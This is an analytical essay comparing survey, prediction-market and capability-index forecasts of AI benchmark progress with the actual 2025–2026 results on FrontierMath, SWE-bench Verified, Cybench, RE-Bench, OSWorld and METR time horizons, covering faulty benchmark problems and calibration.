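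This observation fits what happened next, and it gave forecasters of the benchmark a reason to expect high scores soon. He used it instead to warn against reading high FrontierMath scores as a sign of general mathematical ability, because o3-mini scored 32% in OpenAI's tests but could not, as far as he knew, solve a single recent IMO problem.

He was less helpful on the speed of progress. After o3's first FrontierMath result, the benchmark's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, had expected the model to win an easy IMO gold, and the post treated this as an overreaction. A few months later, Yang-Hui He recounts, a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard. Someone who reads the questions carefully and knows what current models can do may still not foresee how good the next models will be.

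A reader can also find faulty questions. At launch, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems had an error. The next day, a member of the Lean community (2024), which writes computer-checked proofs, asked how sure anyone was that the answers had no mistakes. Four months later, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reported that it took only five minutes to see that the first public sample problem made no sense as written. The problem's writer agreed that a formula was wrong, but thought that models could still work out what he meant.

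Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI had published five sample problems at launch. The chance that at least one of the five was faulty would be 23% if 5% of all problems had errors, and 93% if 42% did. One bad sample was therefore only moderate evidence of a high error rate, but anyone who read the problem could have noticed the fault more than a year before the correction.

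Besiroglu and colleagues publicly disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions, owned them, and had access to all but 50 of the solutions. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but a lab that pays for a benchmark has a reason to care about its score there. A forecaster could reasonably expect scores on such a test to rise faster. The forecaster would also need to decide whose results to predict, because OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini and Epoch AI reported 11%, probably in large part because OpenAI used a stronger internal set-up.

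A forecaster can also learn more from results on individual problems than from the overall score. In October 2025, the best single run on FrontierMath solved 29% of the problems, but models had solved 57% at least once across all runs, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Problems that a model has solved once are good candidates for later models to solve reliably. Some of the other 43% were probably faulty, so even the 57% figure may have understated how close models were to solving all the sound problems.

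## Forecasts from shared structure and human forecasts on the same benchmarks

To compare human judgement with a method based on general capability, we need both kinds of forecast for the same benchmark and the same date. Three benchmarks nearly meet this requirement, all with forecasts for the end of 2025. In a survey that the website AI Digest opened in late 2024, 421 people predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be a year later. Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for three of these benchmarks in early 2025. They projected Elo ratings, their measure of general capability, from release dates and converted the ratings into benchmark scores.

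### The forecasts for the end of 2025

The starting scores, survey medians and results below come from Epoch AI's review of the survey. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so three benchmarks have two starting scores. A positive error means the forecast was too high.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Survey median | Elo-based forecast | Result | Survey error | Elo-based error |
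|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 87% | 80.9% | +7.1 | +6.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% | −20 | −16 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 0.73 (low elicitation) | 1.13 | −0.03 | −0.40 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | None | 72.6% | −12.6 | |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | None | 40.7% | −0.7 | |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, where the Elo-based forecasts assume high elicitation, the two approaches made nearly the same errors. Both were somewhat too high on software and much too low on hacking. The mean absolute error over the two benchmarks is 13.6 points for the survey and 11.1 for the Elo-based method. (Pimpale and colleagues give 85% instead of 87% for SWE-bench Verified in their introduction, which would lower the second figure to about 10.)

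That difference is too small to favour either approach. The two Cybench forecasts were four points apart, which is fewer than two of the benchmark's 39 tasks. The two SWE-bench Verified forecasts differed by five of 500 problems. The Cybench result comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 tasks, according to a post by the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra on Planned Obsolescence.

Both approaches did far better on Cybench than a forecast of no change, which would have been 47 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, copying o3's score would have given an error of 9.2 points, only slightly larger than the survey's.

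RE-Bench is the only benchmark on which the survey did clearly better, but the Elo-based forecast was at a disadvantage there because it relied on results from METR, which had put little effort into elicitation. On the other two benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues' low-elicitation forecasts were 54% and 55%, both about 27 points too low. We can compare the three misses in logits, using the S-curve they fitted to RE-Bench, which levels off at 1.67. By this measure, the RE-Bench forecast was the most accurate of their low-elicitation forecasts, at 1.0 logits too low, while the other two were each 1.3 too low.

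A high-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench could have been too high or too low. Moving from low to high elicitation raised the forecast by 1.74 logits on SWE-bench Verified and by 0.46 on Cybench. The SWE-bench Verified increase would have raised the RE-Bench forecast to 1.36, and the Cybench increase would have raised it to 0.92. The actual result was 1.13.

The survey also provides some evidence about how well people judge their own uncertainty. Participants could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result:

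| Benchmark | Valid ranges | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |

The average is about 81%, which is very good. But only about four in ten participants gave a range, and they may have been the more careful ones. All the ranges for a benchmark are also checked against the same result, so these are five tests of calibration rather than several hundred. Pimpale and colleagues gave intervals for the dates of milestones but not for the January scores, so we can't compare the calibration of the two approaches.

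### The reasons forecasters gave

A few dozen participants explained their forecasts. Epoch AI sees two likely reasons for the low Cybench forecasts. Some participants described how hard they expected the test to be without extrapolating from existing scores, and it isn't clear how they turned that impression into a number. Others expected labs to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

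The second reason is about publication, so misjudged difficulty can explain only part of the error. Extrapolation wouldn't have fixed most of the error either, since Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated and their forecast was only four points higher than the survey's. They had warned that people had made little effort to get high scores on Cybench and that reasoning models might speed up progress. Either factor could explain why both forecasts were too low.

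On SWE-bench Verified, participants argued that coding suits reasoning models, that labs work specifically on this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and was slightly puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty questions had capped scores at around 80%, since estimates of the error rate were between 5% and 10%. Claude Fable 5's score of 95% in June 2026, reported in Towards AI's *TAI #209*, supports that doubt.

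The OSWorld forecasts depended more on what people thought the tasks required. OSWorld has 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Participants who gave high forecasts saw mostly engineering problems that labs could solve with enough time and effort. Those who gave low forecasts thought models would struggle to interpret what was on the screen. Epoch AI thinks the second group overstated this obstacle, because a model can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. Probably few people knew this at the time, but someone who had tried the tasks might have noticed.

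Some participants made impossible forecasts for RE-Bench, predicting scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for its seven tasks. Those who predicted at least 1.2 tended to expect labs to optimise for this kind of task and reasoning models to be good at it. Those who predicted between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement, while those below 0.9 gave little explanation.

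#### How the FrontierMath forecast came out right

The survey's FrontierMath median was off by less than a point, partly by luck. Participants who answered before o3 had a median about 30% below the eventual result, while the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it, and the overall median fell between the two. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of 413 forecasters answered after o3. A different mix of early and late answers would have made the error larger.

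Faulty problems also affected the result. Given Epoch AI's ceiling of 57% for the original Tiers 1–3, the best model's score of 40.7% means that it solved about 71% of the sound problems. Someone who predicted 40% and believed the launch estimate that one problem in 20 was faulty would have expected models to solve only about 42% of the sound problems. The forecast of the published score was very accurate, but most participants probably underestimated how good models would become at this kind of mathematics.

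The faults may also have made a better judgement look wrong. In May 2025, Epoch AI's reviewer wrote that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and considered even 75% a reasonable forecast. The reviewer reasoned that about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most of both would score close to 75%. After the result, the reviewer concluded that these levels didn't separate the problems models could solve from those they couldn't, and that o3's jump had influenced the forecast too much. But 75% is close to the 71% above. The 71% is approximate, because some faults may not have made a problem unsolvable.

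A capability curve fitted to the early scores would have had the same problem, unless the forecaster had known to lower its ceiling.

### How comparable the forecasts are

The three shared benchmarks are a weak test of forecasting from the structure of existing scores, mainly because the Elo-based method measures capability from people's votes and not from a score matrix. Pimpale and colleagues found that Elo and PC-1 were closely related (R² = 0.74), but about a quarter of the variance is unexplained, so a forecast from PC-1 or the ECI could have been noticeably better or worse.

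The three benchmarks weren't new either, since Pimpale and colleagues already had scores for at least eight models on each. FrontierMath was the closest to new, having been out for less than two months when o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. But there appears to be no capability-based forecast from that time to compare with the survey.

The forecasters also had different information. About two-thirds of the survey's participants already knew about o3, while Pimpale and colleagues fitted their method almost entirely to models released before reasoning models. Yet on Cybench, where expecting faster progress would have improved a forecast, the survey median was lower than the method's forecast. Some participants may not have used the information about o3. The survey's organisers updated its reference scores only several weeks after it opened, and some forecasters still reasoned from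 a score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified rather than o3's 71.7%.

Several of the results depend on who ran the test:

- The RE-Bench result is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if somebody had tested them. The maximum score also varies from 1.25 to 2.53 between tasks, so leaving out two of them could shift the average.
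- The 24% starting score on FrontierMath came from OpenAI, while the final score came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was only 18.7%.
- On Cybench, Anthropic had reimplemented only 39 of the 40 tasks.
- OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting and final scores come from different versions. Epoch AI also raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, which doubled the survey's error.

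Finally, the comparison is between the median of several hundred human forecasts and a single statistical method. Taking a median cancels out many individual errors, so a typical participant would have had a larger error than the survey median did. A fairer comparison might combine several statistical methods in the same way, or use one person's forecasts.

AI Digest recruited most of the participants through its newsletter and posts on X, so they weren't a representative sample of the public or of AI researchers. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, but they scored about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later.

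Individual forecasters' errors also suggest that general expectations about progress mattered more than insight into particular benchmarks. Three employees of the AI Futures Project finished 10th, 16th and 41st. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected. Compared with other forecasters, one did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress. Cotra came third, although she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

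### Whether the milestones arrived on time

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% around March 2026. The best score was 80.9% at the end of 2025 and had reached 95% by June 2026, so the forecast was at most about three months off.

The other two milestones arrived earlier than expected. Pimpale and colleagues' central forecast for a score of 1 on RE-Bench was December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, which passed that score, came out in November 2025, 13 months earlier but still inside their very wide 95% interval, which began in August 2025.

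They also expected 90% on Cybench in December 2026. AI Updates' *Benchmark Update* (2026), an unsigned digest that cites an unofficial website, lists a score of 100% for Claude Mythos 5 in June. If that is right, a model reached 90% at least six months early. The interval for Cybench began in April 2026, so the milestone fell inside it only if no model passed 90% before then.

These dates are consistent with the warning that Pimpale and colleagues gave about reasoning models, although only the RE-Bench forecast assumed low elicitation.

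### An ECI-based forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra made a forecast that relied much more directly on the shared structure of benchmark scores. The best ECI at the time was 154, for Gemini 3 Pro, and the frontier had recently risen by 15.5 points a year. She extended this trend to project an ECI of 169 at the end of 2026. For FrontierMath Tier 4 and any other benchmark in the index that was far from saturation, her median forecast was the score implied by that ECI.

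She therefore used her judgement to choose a method rather than to estimate how hard each test was. The results test the method without comparing it with a separate human forecast.

#### The capability trend

The table compares the best ECI during 2026 with a straight line from 154 in mid-January to Cotra's 169 at the end of December.

| Date | Straight line | Best ECI | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
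| June 9 | 160 | 162.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| October 23 | 166 | 169 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| November 11 | 167 | 174 | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The October figure comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026) and the November one from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), both in *The Epoch Brief*. The forecast was two or three points behind for most of the year, then fell further behind with Claude Fable 5.2. It was five points too low with seven weeks left. Bogaart and colleagues note that 174 is also above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

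Part of the gap comes from the starting point, since GPT-5.2 Pro had already reached 155.1 in December 2025 in Epoch AI's later data. From there, the frontier rose at about 21 points a year, a third faster than Cotra assumed. In August, Cotra estimated on Planned Obsolescence that AI was reaching the milestones on her list 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. Those milestones were tasks such as playing video games and planning events, so her estimate is some evidence of faster progress that doesn't depend on the index.

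A model's published ECI can also change. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. By October 23, their scores were 169 and 166. Epoch AI refits all the values whenever new results arrive, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) also describes a change to the method. Shifts of two or three points are about half the size of Cotra's error, so an ECI forecast should specify which version of the index will be used to score it.

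An error of five ECI points can shift a predicted score near 50% by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the benchmark's slope.

#### From the index to benchmark scores

Cotra wrote that an ECI of 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. She expected the actual score to be slightly lower, perhaps 80%, because progress would probably slow near saturation. But the S-curve already flattens as scores approach 100%, so her adjustment partly double-counts the slowdown. The adjustment would make sense if the last problems were unusually hard or faulty, and many did turn out to be faulty.

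Neither 80% nor 85% was a realistic score on the original problems, because a model that solved every sound problem would score only about 57%. The forecast can come true only on the corrected version that Epoch AI released in June.

On that version, models have very probably passed 85%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, and Tiers 1–3 are easier. A curve through 40.7% at an ECI of 154 and 85% at 169 gives about 92% at 174. This estimate is rough because the 40.7% score comes from the uncorrected problems.

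Tier 4 allows a closer look at how well the ECI converts into scores. Cotra gave no figure for it, but the figures in *A benchmark is a sensor* imply a curve with a difficulty of 161.6 and a slope of about 0.20. It isn't necessarily the curve that she would have used in January. It gives these predictions:

| Capability used | Predicted Tier 4 score |
|---|---|
| 166, GPT-6 Astra's first general ECI | 71% |
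| 169, Cotra's forecast for the end of the year | 82% |
| 170, GPT-6 Astra's first maths ECI | 85% |

All three are well below GPT-6 Astra's score of 98%. Using the model's maths ECI instead of its general ECI roughly halves the error. That improvement is partly circular, because the maths index probably includes the Tier 4 score itself. But Lee found that the model was weaker at software, with an ECI of 164, six points below its maths ECI. A single capability number would have hidden that difference.

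The conversion therefore seems to have added its own error on Tier 4, in the same direction as the error in the capability trend. Labs may have improved their models faster at mathematics than at other things, as the maths ECI suggests. The curve may also have been too shallow or its difficulty too high, because faulty problems had held down the earlier scores.

#### Other benchmarks from the survey

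Scores on the other benchmarks from the 2025 survey are now mostly too high to test forecasts well. SWE-bench Verified is at 95% or more, and Cybench may be at 100%. Claude Fable 5 reached 85% on OSWorld-Verified in June. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is on OSWorld 2.0, a different test, and matches the survey's result for the original OSWorld only by coincidence. Comparing forecasting methods over 2027 would require newer tests, such as OWE-Bench.

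### Human forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran a second survey, which closed on January 25, 2026, and it included a question on the highest ECI of the year. It can't be scored until after December 31. A prediction market built to match that question, Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, gives some idea of what people expected. These are the probabilities in two snapshots:

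| Highest ECI in 2026 | Earlier snapshot | Later snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 165 | 17% | 10% |
| 165–170 | 21% | 18% |
| 170–175 | 29% | 28% |
| 175–180 | 19% | 26% |
| 180 or more | 14% | 19% |

If we spread the probability evenly within each band, the median was about 172 in the earlier snapshot and about 174 in the later one, when the Manifold market had 28 traders. Both medians were closer to the current record than the trend's 169.

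This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison for 2026, and it slightly favours the human traders. But the snapshots have no dates. They are probably from early in the year, because traders still gave a final score below 155 a nearly 2% chance. Even so, a few weeks of extra results could explain part of the traders' lead over Cotra, which was about three points in the earlier snapshot and five in the later one. The traders could also see the trend she used, so their forecasts may have been that trend plus a small increase. They were also predicting the index rather than scores on a particular benchmark.

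Beyond these cases, there appears to be no published pair of human and structure-based forecasts for the same benchmark and date. We can construct a pair for METR's time horizons, though only one of the two was a real forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, three groups predicted the longest software task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The starting point was 1.5 hours on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among generalist forecasters with strong records, and 3 among the public.

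The ECI trend would have given a higher figure. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the frontier would gain about ten points between April 20 and the end of December, enough for two doublings, which would bring the time horizon to about six hours. This assumes that the rule still holds and applies at 80% success, neither of which is certain. But the two forecasts differ by nearly a factor of two, so METR's results at the end of the year should help show which was closer.
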